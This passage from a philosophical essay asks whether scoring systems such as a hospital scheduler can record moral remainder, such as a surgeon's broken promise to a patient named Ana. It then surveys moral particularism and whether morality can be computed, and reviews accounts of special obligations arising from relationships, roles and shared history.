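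Jones fails to do what he ought to do, but in Ana's case the surgeon ought to break the promise in order to save Ben's life. A rule that demands an apology only after a violated duty would not apply here. The rule must instead require the surgeon to explain and make it up to the patient whenever a promise was in force and the surgeon did not keep it. To use this rule, a system must still have the promise on record after Ben's claim has defeated it, which Horty's defaults allow. A system that stores only its final verdict cannot apply the rule.

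### Choosing the maximum

Van Fraassen wrote his 1973 essay against what he called the axiological thesis, which equates what ought to be with whatever is better overall. He thought deontic logic should not rest on it, because logic should not exclude tenable ethical positions. *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic* replies that no deontic logic could satisfy this demand as he formulated it. The hospital's scheduler has the axiological thesis built into it, regardless of who is right about logic.

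The scheduler gives each option x a score u(x) and returns the option with the largest score. Here u(Ana) = 9 and u(Ben) = 10, so it returns Ben. It would also return Ben if u(Ana) were 0 or 9.99, so nobody can infer Ana's claim from the result. A designer could make the program also print the margin, which is 1, but that only measures how close the decision was. If Ben stood to gain 100 units, the margin would be 91, and the surgeon would still have broken the same promise to Ana.

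Decision theory has a quantity called regret, which sounds more promising. The regret of an act is the best available score minus the score obtained. It is useful when the person choosing does not know all the facts. Suppose Ben's condition may turn out to be serious or mild:

| | Ben's condition is serious | Ben's condition is mild |
|---|---|---|
| Score for operating on Ben | 10 | 4 |
| Score for operating on Ana | 9 | 9 |
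| Regret for operating on Ben | 0 | 5 |
| Regret for operating on Ana | 1 | 0 |

A cautious hospital might minimise the largest possible regret. It would operate on Ana, because the worst regret in her row is 1, compared with 5 in Ben's.

If the surgeon operates on Ben and his condition proves to be serious, the regret is 10 − 10 = 0. Any best act has zero regret, because the score obtained is the best available score. Counting the promise doesn't change this. If it adds half a unit to Ana's option, her score rises to 9.5 and the regret for choosing Ben is still zero. If it adds two units, the regret for choosing Ben is 1, but then Ben was the wrong choice. The formula therefore can't capture moral remainder, which is what persists after a right choice. Regret can be positive after a reasonable choice made in ignorance, but then it measures the loss from not knowing enough.

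### A separate score for each value

A designer can preserve more information by giving each option separate scores for health and promises kept, instead of adding them up. Operating on Ana scores (9, 1) and operating on Ben scores (10, 0). Neither option is better on both counts, and if the hospital chooses Ben, the record shows a shortfall of 1 on promises. If Ana has released the surgeon from the promise, the scores are (9, 0) and (10, 0), and choosing Ben involves no shortfall. Separate scores therefore distinguish an outweighed promise from a cancelled one, as default logic does.

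The hospital still has to choose, and if it combines the two scores into a total, it must also store them separately to keep this information. The record also doesn't identify whom the surgeon let down, because a shortfall of 1 on promises is the same number whether it was Ana or somebody else. The designer could add a separate score for every promise, with the names of the people who made and received it, but most of the useful information would then be in the names.

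### Moral regret in "Bounded Morality"

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats moral reasoning as a calculation on a limited budget. A planner can use the budget for breadth, by distinguishing more people and more of the connections between them, or for depth, by following consequences further into the future. The paper defines moral regret as the value of the plan an unlimited reasoner would choose, minus the value of the plan the limited planner chooses. Both values are sums of welfare over all future time, with later welfare counting for less.

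The paper's example concerns content moderation on a network of five accounts, made up of two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links them. Sanctioning an account makes it less polarised immediately but creates resentment, which spreads and fades slowly. The moderator can sanction only the extremists or sanction the connector too. Scores are negative because they measure polarisation and disagreement, so a score closer to zero is better. Over two steps, sanctioning all three accounts scores better, at −0.088 against −0.297. Over all future time, sanctioning only the extremists scores better, at −0.634 against −0.955. A planner that looks only two steps ahead therefore has a moral regret of about 0.322, the difference between the two long-run scores. A planner that looks ten steps ahead sanctions only the extremists and has a regret of zero.

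A planner that groups the extremists and the connector together has to treat all three alike, and its regret is about 0.322 no matter how far ahead it plans.

This is a reasonable way to measure the moral loss from crude or short-sighted planning, but it is still decision-theoretic regret, calculated from a richer score. Suppose the moderators had promised one of the extremists a warning before any sanction. If sanctioning the extremists at once is still the best plan, its moral regret is zero, and nothing in the formula indicates that anyone deserves an explanation. The welfare function in Kanwal and colleagues includes terms for pairs of people, so a designer could subtract something for the broken promise. The best plan would then have a slightly lower value, but its regret would still be zero.

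If the welfare function leaves promises out, moral regret can even be assigned to the wrong person. In Ross's example, breaking a promise produces one unit more good than keeping it, so the person who keeps the promise has a moral regret of 1 and the person who breaks it has none.

Kanwal and colleagues represent rule-based ethics by excluding every plan that breaks a rule. They note that this can leave no permitted plans, which they call moral infeasibility. This is the closest their framework comes to a dilemma. For example, one rule requires the surgeon to save Ana, another requires the surgeon to save Ben, and no plan satisfies both. But an empty set of plans contains no information about what the surgeon should do for the family of the patient who dies.

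### A loss and a debt

Suppose the hospital improves its scheduler so that it records what each patient loses. When Ben gets the operation, the program records a loss of 9 for Ana and a loss of 9 for another patient, who would have gained as much as Ana but had been promised nothing. Both entries are accurate, but they are identical even though only Ana has a claim on the surgeon.

Besides the amount, a record of a debt needs to show who owes it, to whom, what they must do, and whether it has ended. Ana can waive the explanation and the next slot she is owed, but she cannot waive the numbness in her hand. Once the surgeon has made amends, the recorded debt should fall to zero while the recorded loss stays the same. A program that keeps only one number for each patient cannot record both correctly.

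A program with a rule about unkept promises could do better. It could establish that the promise was in force, that Ana never released the surgeon from it and that the operation went to Ben, and derive that the surgeon ought to call her. Printing that conclusion would not fulfil the duty, so the surgeon would still owe Ana the call.

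## What is moral particularism, and does it show that morality cannot be put into rules?

A rule about unkept promises has to cover more cases than Ana releasing the surgeon from the promise. If she got the promise by threatening the surgeon or lying about her symptoms, the surgeon might owe her nothing. Generalists, who hold that moral principles play a fundamental part in morality, tend to think that someone could list all such conditions or at least explain what belongs on the list. Particularists think moral thought can do without principles, so to them it wouldn't matter if nobody could do either.

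According to Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, particularists have variously claimed that there are no true moral principles, that we have no good evidence for any, and that morality does not depend on them. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, defends only the last of these claims in his later work. This allows that morality may have patterns which someone could state as principles. Generalists, like particularists, advise looking closely at each case, so that advice alone does not make a view particularist. Chappell (2005), in a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, complains that many writers confuse the advice with particularism, and adds that a dislike of "mechanical" decisions does not amount to particularism either.

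A principle such as "keep your promises" can mean that breaking a promise is always wrong, or only that it always counts against an act. Ross rejected the absolute reading but accepted the weaker one, and Dancy rejects both. A designer who gives the hospital's scheduler a fixed number of points for every promise is relying on the weaker principle, so Dancy's argument applies to the improved scheduler as well as the original.

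### Dancy's argument

Dancy starts with the holism of reasons, the claim that a fact can count for an act in one case and count for nothing, or against it, in another. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, illustrates this with a belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy denies that the appearance is still a weak reason to believe the thing is red, outweighed by what I know about the drug.

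Dancy thinks reasons for action work in the same way. The lecture handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) collects several of his moral examples, including Little Joe, a boy who squashes worms in the rain for fun. Pleasure is usually a reason for doing something, but Joe's pleasure in squashing worms counts against what he does. Dancy adds that nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral, so it would be odd if only moral reasons had to work the same way in every case.

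One could object to both examples. A utilitarian may say that Joe's pleasure does count in favour of squashing the worms, and that Joe's character is what disturbs us. According to the handout, the drug case may also not be typical of reasons for belief, since it is much harder to imagine a similar reversal in whatever gives us reason to believe that 1 + 2 = 3.

Dancy next separates a reason from the conditions that affect it. If I promised to do something, the promise is a reason to do it. If someone forced me to promise, the promise may be no reason at all. Dancy calls the absence of force an enabler, because it allows the promise to be a reason but is not itself a reason to do what I promised. Force is a disabler, which stops the promise from being a reason. Ana's releasing the surgeon from the promise would also be a disabler, and Cullity calls this effect undermining. Other facts change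 a reason's strength. If a woman is in trouble, my being the only other person around may be an intensifier, which strengthens my reason to help her. An attenuator weakens a reason, as the arrival of a better-qualified helper might.

A generalist can try to write these conditions into the principle, so that a promise is a reason if nobody forced it, if the promised act is not immoral, and so on. Dancy objects that as the formula grows, it stops describing a reason and instead guarantees that it contains one. He sees no argument that a reason needs such a guarantee. The surgeon's promise can be a reason to operate on Ana even if nobody can list everything that would have cancelled it. This is how he gets from holism to the claim that moral thought does not depend on principles.

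Dancy also asks how anyone could learn from one case that promises always count. A generalist might answer that a fact matters in a case if it would settle the question on its own, and that if it would do so in one case, it would do so in every case. Dancy replies that any fact would settle the question if it were the only relevant one. He compares the test to measuring one footballer's contribution to a win by asking what would have happened with no other players on the field.

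Dancy holds that people learn from experience the various differences a fact can make. He compares this knowledge to knowing how to use the word "and". Someone who knew only that "and" joins two statements would be puzzled by "the smoke rose higher and higher", or by a parent who finds a child downstairs at midnight and asks, "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers understand these uses without tracing them to a core meaning. Dancy thinks a person can understand cruelty or promising in the same way.

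### McDowell on what a kind person knows

John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) argues for a related conclusion without relying on the difference between reasons and enablers. McDowell asks what a kind person knows. Kind people notice when a situation calls for kindness, and act for that reason. But sometimes an act will upset one person, and the important fact is that another person has a right to it. Somebody who always spared people's feelings would then do the wrong thing, so genuine kindness requires a sense of fairness. McDowell extends the argument to all the virtues and concludes that there is a single ability to recognise what situations require.

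McDowell denies that anyone can write down what this ability enables a person to know. Aristotle said that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. McDowell adds that if people tried to reduce their moral outlook to a code, they would eventually meet a case where applying it mechanically struck them as wrong. They need not have changed their minds, because the code may never have captured what they thought.

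This is a claim about what reasonable adults will find if they try, and McDowell does not prove it. He spends more effort on the objection that nothing seems to make a kind person's judgements consistent if no rule guides them. He answers with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil told to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that this is the same procedure. The pupil's earlier answers and sincere statement, "I'm adding 2 each time," were all compatible with this continuation.

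McDowell argues that we can trust people who can add, but that our trust rests on a shared human sense of what counts as going on in the same way. In his view, a formula cannot replace this sense, because people need it to understand the formula. If even arithmetic depends on this sense, then depending on it more openly does not make a kind person's judgements irrational.

McDowell illustrates this ability with the example of someone who wants to go to a pleasant party but has a friend in trouble who could use some comfort. Both facts could move them, but a virtuous person sees the friend's trouble as the one that matters. McDowell thinks nobody could rank concerns in advance in a way that would settle every such case. He also says that the important fact silences the others instead of outweighing them, so a courageous person who rightly faces a danger does not see it as any reason to run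 away.

Silencing does not fit Ana's case very well. If Ben's need silenced the promise, the surgeon would seem to have nothing to make up to Ana. McDowell allows that sometimes people can only do their best in a bad situation, but he does not explain how a silenced claim could leave something owed.

McDowell's argument about rules applies even to addition, so it cannot by itself show that something is beyond calculation. A pocket calculator can add 2 to 1000 without sharing anyone's sense of similarity. A follower of Wittgenstein may answer that the calculator counts as adding only because people who share that sense built it and read its display, but even if that is true, it still displays 1002. A critic of formal systems needs McDowell's separate claim that no code would fit a mature moral outlook.

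Generalists have a similar reply to the idea that virtuous people simply see what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that a person can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if rules govern grammar. People may therefore follow moral rules they cannot state.

### Reasons that never change sides

Roger Crisp and Brad Hooker object that Dancy describes reasons incompletely. On their view, what he calls reasons and enablers are parts of one larger reason. The surgeon's full reason for operating on Ana is a freely made, informed promise to do something permissible. That larger reason favours operating wherever it occurs, so the examples don't support holism.

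Dancy replies that this includes things in the reason that don't belong there. A surgeon asked why Ana should have the slot would mention the promise, but would be unlikely to mention that Ana had never threatened anyone. If reasons included this much, the same reason would also seldom occur twice. But the handout answers Dancy's complaint that the list of conditions keeps growing by arguing that it is hard to think of more than three or four plausible enablers for any of his cases. Väyrynen observes that the two sides begin with different judgements about what the reason is, so further examples are unlikely to settle the dispute.

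Crisp also suggests that the virtues supply reasons that never vary. Lying may be harmless in a game of bluff, but dishonesty always counts against an act, and generosity always counts in favour. This would give morality a fixed core and explain why less basic reasons change. Dancy's counterexample is a torturer with sweat on his brow. Wiping it away would be considerate, but that is no reason to do it. Dancy thinks even cruelty may occasionally be called for.

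Rebecca Stangl, who writes about the virtues, takes a position between these. A virtue aims at something, and an act that hits one virtue's target may badly miss another's, as when a merciful act is unjust. She thinks a vice always counts against an act, because a vice is a tendency to miss such targets. If she is right, the torturer example succeeds but Dancy's claim about cruelty fails.

Hooker also objects that particularism would be bad for us. People use principles partly to reassure each other. Ana can plan her life around the surgeon's promise because she expects surgeons to give promises weight, and she might be less confident in one who decided each time whether a promise mattered. Dancy answers that a particularist can be completely firm about a particular case. But Ana needs to know in advance that the surgeon will be firm about hers. Hooker's objection gives hospitals a good reason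 to adopt rules, though it does not show that the rules are true without exception.

### Principles with room for context

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument but deny that it supports particularism. They point out that a principle can specify how a reason changes with its context. On their reading of Immanuel Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness, and the way of getting it, are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count at all. Whether happiness counts as a reason therefore depends on context, as holists expect, and Kant, who was firmly committed to principles, can state exactly how.

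Dancy responds that if reasons vary with context, it would be a "cosmic accident" for any set of principles to describe them all. McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were simply being a pleasure that involves no malice, pleasure would sometimes be good and sometimes not, and it would be no accident that a short principle could describe when.

McKeever and Ridge's second argument is based on moral knowledge. To know that the surgeon should keep the promise, a person has to be sensitive to anything that might cancel it. Because human minds are limited, they infer that only a finite number of facts can act as reasons, enablers and disablers, and that these facts interact in regular ways. Critics reply that we know things in other areas without ruling out every possible objection. The surgeon can know that Ana is in the waiting room without checking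 that she has no identical twin. It is also not obvious that morality must be simple enough for us to understand all of it.

In Väyrynen's survey, a generalist can avoid listing every exception by using a hedged principle, which holds in suitable conditions and leaves the exceptions open. Such a principle can be trivial, as in "breaking promises is wrong, except when it is not", which explains nothing. To avoid this, the principle has to include whatever makes the fact matter. In his example, inequality may be bad because it is unfair. If some people have less through their own free choice, the inequality may not be unfair, so the explanation for the rule also explains the exception.

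Promises might work this way. According to Hart, a promise gives another person authority over how the promiser acts. If people should not be able to gain that authority by threats, the same principle explains why the surgeon's promise binds and why a forced promise does not. That would give a programmer something better than a list of exceptions, but a person or program would still have to recognise a threat.

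### What a learner picks up

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith start from the way that new facts change our verdicts. Someone breaks a promise, and we think it wrong. We learn that this saved a life and think it right. We then learn that many more people died as a result, and go back to our original view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out the argument they build on this dependence, which in plain words runs:

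1. Two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way.
2. So there is a true statement, perhaps an endless one, that lists every non-moral way an act could be and still be right.
3. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it correctly to new ones.
4. They could do this only if the acts on the list had something in common for them to latch on to.
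5. A statement of what those acts have in common is a moral principle.

Particularists can accept the first two steps. Väyrynen explains that a complete description of a right act would include many irrelevant facts, such as that it took place east of Hollywood. A list of such descriptions would not explain why any act was right, so neither side counts it as a principle.

Dancy rejects step 4. He borrows a psychological theory that people learn many words from typical examples. Birds typically fly and have feathers, but penguins do not fly and some chicks have no feathers. We still recognise them as birds because they have enough of the typical features. Children might learn "right" in the same way, even if right acts share no single feature.

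This is a good reply to the demand for a common feature, but having enough typical features is also a pattern. A program could count the features and compare the total with a threshold. If Dancy's account of learning is correct, people don't need the sort of principle that Jackson, Pettit and Smith wanted, but a program may still be able to calculate what people have learned.

### A score that changes direction

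Critics sometimes argue that because moral reasons depend on context, no formal system could handle them. We can test this with Little Joe. Let p be 1 if he enjoys what he is doing and 0 if he does not. Let h be 1 if he is squashing worms and 0 if he is only splashing in puddles. A program scores his act as follows, where a higher score is better:

score = 2p − 4h − 5ph

The last part, −5ph, is an interaction term. It changes the result only when p and h are both 1, so the formula can treat a combination of facts differently from each fact alone.

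| | Joe does not enjoy it | Joe enjoys it | Difference made by his enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splashing in puddles | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Squashing worms | −4 | −7 | −3 |

Joe's enjoyment raises the score by 2 when he splashes and lowers it by 3 when he squashes worms. The same fact therefore counts for an act in one context and against an act in another, as holists claim it can, and the program needs only one line of arithmetic to represent this.

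The example does expose a limit in simpler systems. Without the interaction term, the score is ap + bh, for fixed numbers a and b. Joe's enjoyment then changes the score by the same amount, a, whatever he is doing, but it should raise the score in one case and lower it in the other. This is an expressive limit, because no choice of a and b will work. It applies to any table that gives each of these facts a fixed number of points and adds them up.

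Even this limit depends on how the designer describes the facts. Let i be 1 if Joe takes an innocent pleasure in splashing, and c be 1 if he takes a cruel pleasure in squashing worms. The formula 2i − 3c − 4h gives the same scores as before, and each fact now has a fixed number of points. Crisp and Hooker do the same thing when they include the conditions in the reason. Philosophers may care a great deal whether the reason is Joe's pleasure, which counts against the act when it comes from squashing worms, or his cruel pleasure, which is always bad, but the choice doesn't change the program's scores.

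Dancy's other distinctions can also be written as simple arithmetic. If p is now 1 when someone has made a promise and d is 1 when the promise was forced, 2p(1 − d) equals 2 for a free promise and 0 for a forced one. An intensifier can multiply a reason's points by more than 1, and an attenuator by less than 1. The arithmetic doesn't show which fact is the reason and which is the condition, since p and h are interchangeable in the term −5ph. A designer who needs that information can use Horty's default logic, in which one rule can exclude another.

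The same method works for any finite list of yes-or-no facts. Two facts produce four situations, and a formula with enough interaction terms can give each situation any score we like. But thirty facts produce more than a billion situations. Unless the facts interact in some regular way, nobody could collect a judgement about each situation, and a designer would have to guess at most of the scores. Holism can therefore make a system very hard to build, but it does not make the right answers uncomputable. A formula with a billion separate terms does not refute particularism either, because, like the endless list of right acts, it might explain nothing.

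### What would put morality beyond computation

A program is a finite set of instructions, so a critic who claims that no program could give the right verdict in every possible case would have to show that no finite description settles those verdicts. This is a much stronger claim than holism, as the formula about Joe shows.

Richard Holton holds that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. Even this may not be enough to show that morality cannot be put into rules, because a short program can generate an endless list if the list has a pattern, as the even numbers do.

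Selim Berker identifies a premise that would be strong enough to show that morality cannot be put into rules. He calls it noncombinatorialism, the view that no finite expression can capture how the reasons in a situation combine to make an act right or wrong. According to the handout, Dancy holds that neither this step nor the earlier one, from ordinary facts to reasons, can be codified. Berker thinks the premise damages particularism itself. We understand a reason as something that counts in favour of an act, and he argues that "counts in favour" becomes an empty metaphor if nobody can say how reasons add up to a verdict. A particularist may answer that we often know which way a fact counts without a formula for the total, but would then need to explain what "counts" means in some other way.

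Another candidate is shapelessness, which Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defines as the thesis that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies have no natural feature in common. McDowell is its best-known source, and Tsu gives it a limited defence against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that philosophers are committed to shapelessness, whether or not they set out to defend it, if they think that a concept such as cruelty cannot be divided into a neutral description and a separate evaluation.

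The word "shapeless" can make a weaker or a stronger claim. It may mean only that we cannot work out a descriptive pattern from the meaning of "cruel". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who knew which acts were cruel might still discover such a pattern. Even if cruel acts shared no single feature, a program might recognise them by their resemblance to typical cases, as people recognise birds. Shapelessness would rule out such a program only if there were no finite pattern of any kind, and generalists reasonably ask for an argument that there is none.

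Defenders of that extreme claim also have to explain how children learn moral words from so few examples. McDowell answers that children share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers, so a little instruction is enough for them to notice the right similarities. This may be how they learn, but it raises a question about human psychology, which is whether people's trained responses follow a finite pattern. If they do, a program could in principle reproduce them, including whatever they get right. To show that it could not, a critic would have to argue that human moral responses have no finite description either, and the examples of worms, drugs and forced promises are not evidence of that.

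## Why do relationships, roles and shared history change what a person ought to do?

People often judge the same act differently depending on who does it to whom, and some of these differences follow a pattern. For *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) first asked 423 Americans, matched to the US population by age, race and gender, how far 20 common relationships should involve care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating. Zero on the scale was neutral, and scores near 100 showed a strong expectation. Housemates scored 87 for reciprocity and 25 for care, while bosses and employees scored 85 for hierarchy and 8 for care.

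The researchers then showed a different group of 1,320 Americans twelve everyday acts, such as walking away from someone who is crying. Each participant rated how wrong the acts would be in one of ten relationships. Participants generally judged an act worse if it went against something the first group expected of that relationship. These expectations alone explained about 30 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 8 per cent for how unlikely the act seemed. A fuller model explained 63 per cent of the variation in average ratings. In a separate comparison, a model using the expectations explained 69 per cent, while models using emotional closeness, mutual dependence or genetic relatedness explained 44 per cent each. Only expectations of reciprocity failed to predict the judgements. Earp and colleagues suggest that "reciprocity" covered two things, since a customer expects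 a fair exchange and a friend expects help when they need it.

How harshly people judge a wrong can depend on their relationship to the wrongdoer, and the pattern varies between countries. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, asked people to imagine being wronged, for example by someone who gave them only half the pay for a job when they had done 80 per cent of the work. Across eight such scenarios, 454 Chinese participants judged parents least harshly and salespeople most harshly. In a later study, Chinese participants were stricter than Americans about superiors, colleagues and salespeople, but Americans were stricter about parents.

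These studies are evidence of what people think, and people may be wrong. If someone's parent keeps their wages and they excuse it, they may be showing proper loyalty, or they may have learned to put up with bad treatment. We need arguments to find out whether relationships really change what we ought to do.

A special obligation is a duty that a person owes only to particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* describes objections to such duties. The person who has the duty may ask why a relationship should oblige them to do more for someone, and people outside the relationship may ask why others should get more help than they do.

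Relationships, roles and history can each produce special obligations, and a person can have one kind without the others. Suppose Ana's surgeon is also her sibling and has made her a promise, but retires before the operation. The colleague who takes over has the same professional duties to Ana, because those belong to the role. The colleague has no family obligations to her and did not make the promise, although the hospital may still have to honour it.

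### Relationships

Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people from drowning, one of whom is his wife. The man might reason that she is his wife and that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations. Williams thought this was "one thought too many", and that the man's wife might have hoped the thought of her would be enough.

This could be a claim about what should move the man or about what makes his act right. If it is only about his motive, an impartial moral theory can accept it, because people who stop to consult a theory during a drowning will save fewer lives. If it is about what makes the act right, then the act needs no impartial principle to justify it.

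Troy Jollimore, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019), goes further than Williams and thinks that the wife's danger should drive everything else from her husband's mind. Raja Halwani replies that the thought of his wife can move him without silencing all other thoughts. Like McDowell's idea of silencing, Jollimore's view has trouble with moral remainder, because a husband who rightly saves his wife may still feel that he should speak to the stranger's family.

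Williams's example doesn't explain why being married to someone should count as a reason. Samuel Scheffler's "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997) offers an explanation based on what it means to value a friendship for its own sake. Someone who values a friendship this way treats the friend's needs as reasons to act that they would not have if the two were strangers. If a person never saw a friend's troubles as any extra reason to help, we would doubt that they valued the friendship. So if we have good reason to value some relationships in this way, we have good reason to think they give us special responsibilities, even if we never agreed to any.

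The argument does not cover every relationship, since members of a violent gang may value their bond without having good reason to. It also faces the outsider's objection that friends already benefit from their friendship, and special duties then give them a further claim on each other's time and money. A lonely person has neither the friendship nor the claim. Scheffler took this objection seriously, and it is probably the strongest one against his view.

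Niko Kolodny reached a similar view by thinking about love. If a man loves his wife because she is witty and kind, he seems to have even more reason to love somebody wittier and kinder. Kolodny answered that the man's reason for loving her is their relationship, which no newcomer shares. He has also tried to explain which relationships justify special treatment by their shared history. The philosopher Nina Brewer-Davis objects that he does not explain why shared history matters, and so cannot defend his claims about which relationships qualify. She explains its importance by the influence that two people have on each other over time.

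Other philosophers limit which relationships can ground special duties, or explain those duties in another way. Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, argues that only loving relationships can ground them. If so, Ana's ordinary dealings with her surgeon could not ground her claim, which would have to rest on the promise or the surgeon's role. Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, tries to explain special treatment by how people come to matter in their own right. This seems closer to how a mother thinks when she comforts her child, since she acts for the child's sake and not the relationship's. But a stranger's child matters just as much in its own right, so the relationship must still be part of the explanation. It could be one of Dancy's enablers, so that the child's distress gives the mother a reason that it doesn't give a passer-by.

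### Care ethics

Care ethicists think that moral philosophy goes wrong by starting with strangers and then trying to make room for families and friends. The psychologist Carol Gilligan helped found this tradition with *In a Different Voice* (1982), which discusses two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Researchers had asked them whether a man called Heinz should steal the drug that would save his dying wife if he could not afford to buy it. Jake thought he should, because a life is worth more than money. Amy worried that Heinz might go to prison and leave his wife with nobody to look after her, and she wanted him to talk to the chemist and find another way. Amy scored lower than Jake on the standard scale of moral development, but Gilligan thought Amy had understood the problem differently, as a breakdown between people who had to go on living together.

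Amy noticed that the question gave Heinz two options when he might have had others, much as the hospital's scheduler can return only "Ana" or "Ben". Gilligan associated Amy's approach with women. Later reviews of the evidence found only small differences between the sexes, but the philosophical point does not depend on those differences.

Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, described caring as close attention to another person and a readiness to act for their purposes instead of one's own. She held that caring is complete only when the other person recognises and responds to it. In *Caring* (1984) she concluded that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she could not complete that relationship without abandoning the people she already cared for. Critics found this hard to accept, and Noddings later modified her position. Virginia Held avoids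 the problem by keeping principles of justice but placing them within a wider network of caring relationships. She also treats care as a practice that people can do well or badly, so a loving parent can still be a poor carer.

The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib made the argument that bears most directly on formal systems. She distinguished between seeing someone as a "generalized other", with the same rights and duties as anyone else, and as a "concrete other", with a particular history, identity and emotional life. Many moral theories require us to treat like cases alike, but Benhabib argued that we cannot tell whether two cases are alike until we know something about the concrete people in them. The scheduler treats Ana the same as any other patient who would gain 9 units. Benhabib wanted to keep universal principles, but her argument leaves open how much a decision-maker has to know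 about Ana before applying them.

Caring can also be a heavy burden on the carer. Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, observes that women do much of this caring as daughters, mothers and wives, and that philosophers hide the burden when they model every special duty on friendship. Friends can largely decide what they will do for each other, but cultural norms may determine what a daughter has to do.

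### Roles

Michael Hardimon gave an influential account of such duties in "Role Obligations" (1994). According to Simmons's *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (2000), Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that comes with an institutional role. His examples of roles include bus driver, citizen and sister. On this account, the role's function determines what the person must do, and the role itself gives the requirement its force.

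People choose some roles, such as bus driver, but not others, such as sister. Hardimon thought that unchosen roles can still bind people if the roles are reflectively acceptable, meaning that people would accept them after thinking them through. He also thought it important that people identify with their roles. A doctor who does so sees a patient's illness as a reason to act, without first checking the terms of employment. *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* also defends identification as a weighty reason to fulfil a role's duties. However, people can identify with terrible roles, and a negligent father still has his duties even if he feels no attachment to fatherhood.

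Simmons defends a version of the view that Hardimon rejected. In its simplest form, this view holds that institutional duties have moral force only if people freely accepted them. Simmons looks for the justification of a duty outside the institution that imposes it. For example, a father may have to support his child because he brought a dependent person into the world, whatever his society means by "father". This explains why no one can create a moral duty just by inventing a job title, but it may not explain everything people owe each other in the roles they are born into.

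Moreau tries to fill this gap by looking at how institutions affect people. An army gives a commanding officer information and authority that her soldiers lack, and it requires them to obey her. Because they depend on her, she has a duty to look after their safety, and she cannot hand that duty to someone better placed. She has this duty even if the army is unjust.

Suppose the officer decides that the war is wrong and that she must stop fighting. Moreau thinks that before she leaves, she must explain her decision, lead her soldiers to safety and give them what supplies she can, and that she may have to check on them later. This is a clear case of moral remainder, and nobody could work out what she owes her soldiers without knowing that she was their commander.

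Moreau thinks a duty assigned by an institution is real only if binding someone to the whole set of duties respects their life as equal in value to other people's. This test is hard to apply. Italian parents may have a duty to let their adult children live at home until they marry, but in practice the fathers give permission and the mothers do the cooking and cleaning. A mother may have a real duty here, because her children depend on her, and also a fair complaint about having it. Moreau admits she doesn't know where to draw the line between a duty that demands great sacrifice and one that fails to respect the person bound by it.

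Confucian role ethics treats roles as more basic. Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, who developed this reading of early Chinese philosophy, hold that a person has no self separate from their roles. I am this woman's son and that man's teacher, and I become a good person by living these roles well. In one passage of the *Analects*, a governor praises an upright man who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that there is uprightness in this. But loyalty need not mean silence at home, since the *Analects* also tells children to object gently when their parents do wrong.

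Many scholars think Confucius was more concerned with virtues than Ames and Rosemont allow. The oldest criticism of his emphasis on family came from Mozi, a Chinese philosopher of the fifth century BCE, who thought people should care for other families as they care for their own. Mozi imagined a man setting out on a dangerous journey, and asked whether he would leave his family with a friend who cared for everyone impartially or with one who favoured his own relatives. Mozi thought even opponents of impartial care would choose the impartial friend. They probably would, but this shows only what they want from other people, because the traveller is still trying to do the best for his own family.

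### Shared history

Ross thought that some duties rest on what has already happened. Making a promise creates a duty to keep it, wronging someone creates a duty to make amends, and receiving a kindness creates a duty of gratitude. None of these duties requires a close relationship, since a person can owe an apology to a stranger they met once.

A good account of promises has to explain why breaking one wrongs a particular person. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, treated promising as a useful social practice that people who benefit from it should support. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) objects that this explains why someone who breaks a promise does wrong, but not why they wrong the person they promised. If the surgeon's only fault were taking unfair advantage of the practice, everyone who supports it would have the same complaint as Ana. The paper proposes that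 people who contribute to a cooperative practice also have a claim to its benefits. Ana could then say that she had done her part and that the surgeon owed her what the practice provides.

People can spoil gratitude by treating it as a debt. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes Lisa, who thanks her friend Helen for supporting her through a long depression. Helen replies that Lisa deserved it after all she had done for Helen, and that she will probably ask the same of Lisa one day. Everything Helen says may be true, but Lisa might find it chilling. Customs also affect what counts as thanks. Moreau notes that a North American student may give a professor a moderately priced bottle of wine for writing references, but not perfume or a 1959 Dom Pérignon. A record that the student owed thanks would not be enough to show which of these gifts was appropriate.

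Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about. Under an end-state principle, only the structure of the distribution matters, so my having ten units and your having five is exactly as just as the reverse. Under a historical principle, it also matters how each of us came to have what we have. Nozick pointed out that nobody judges whether a prisoner is being treated justly by looking only at how little he has. We also want to know whether he committed a crime.

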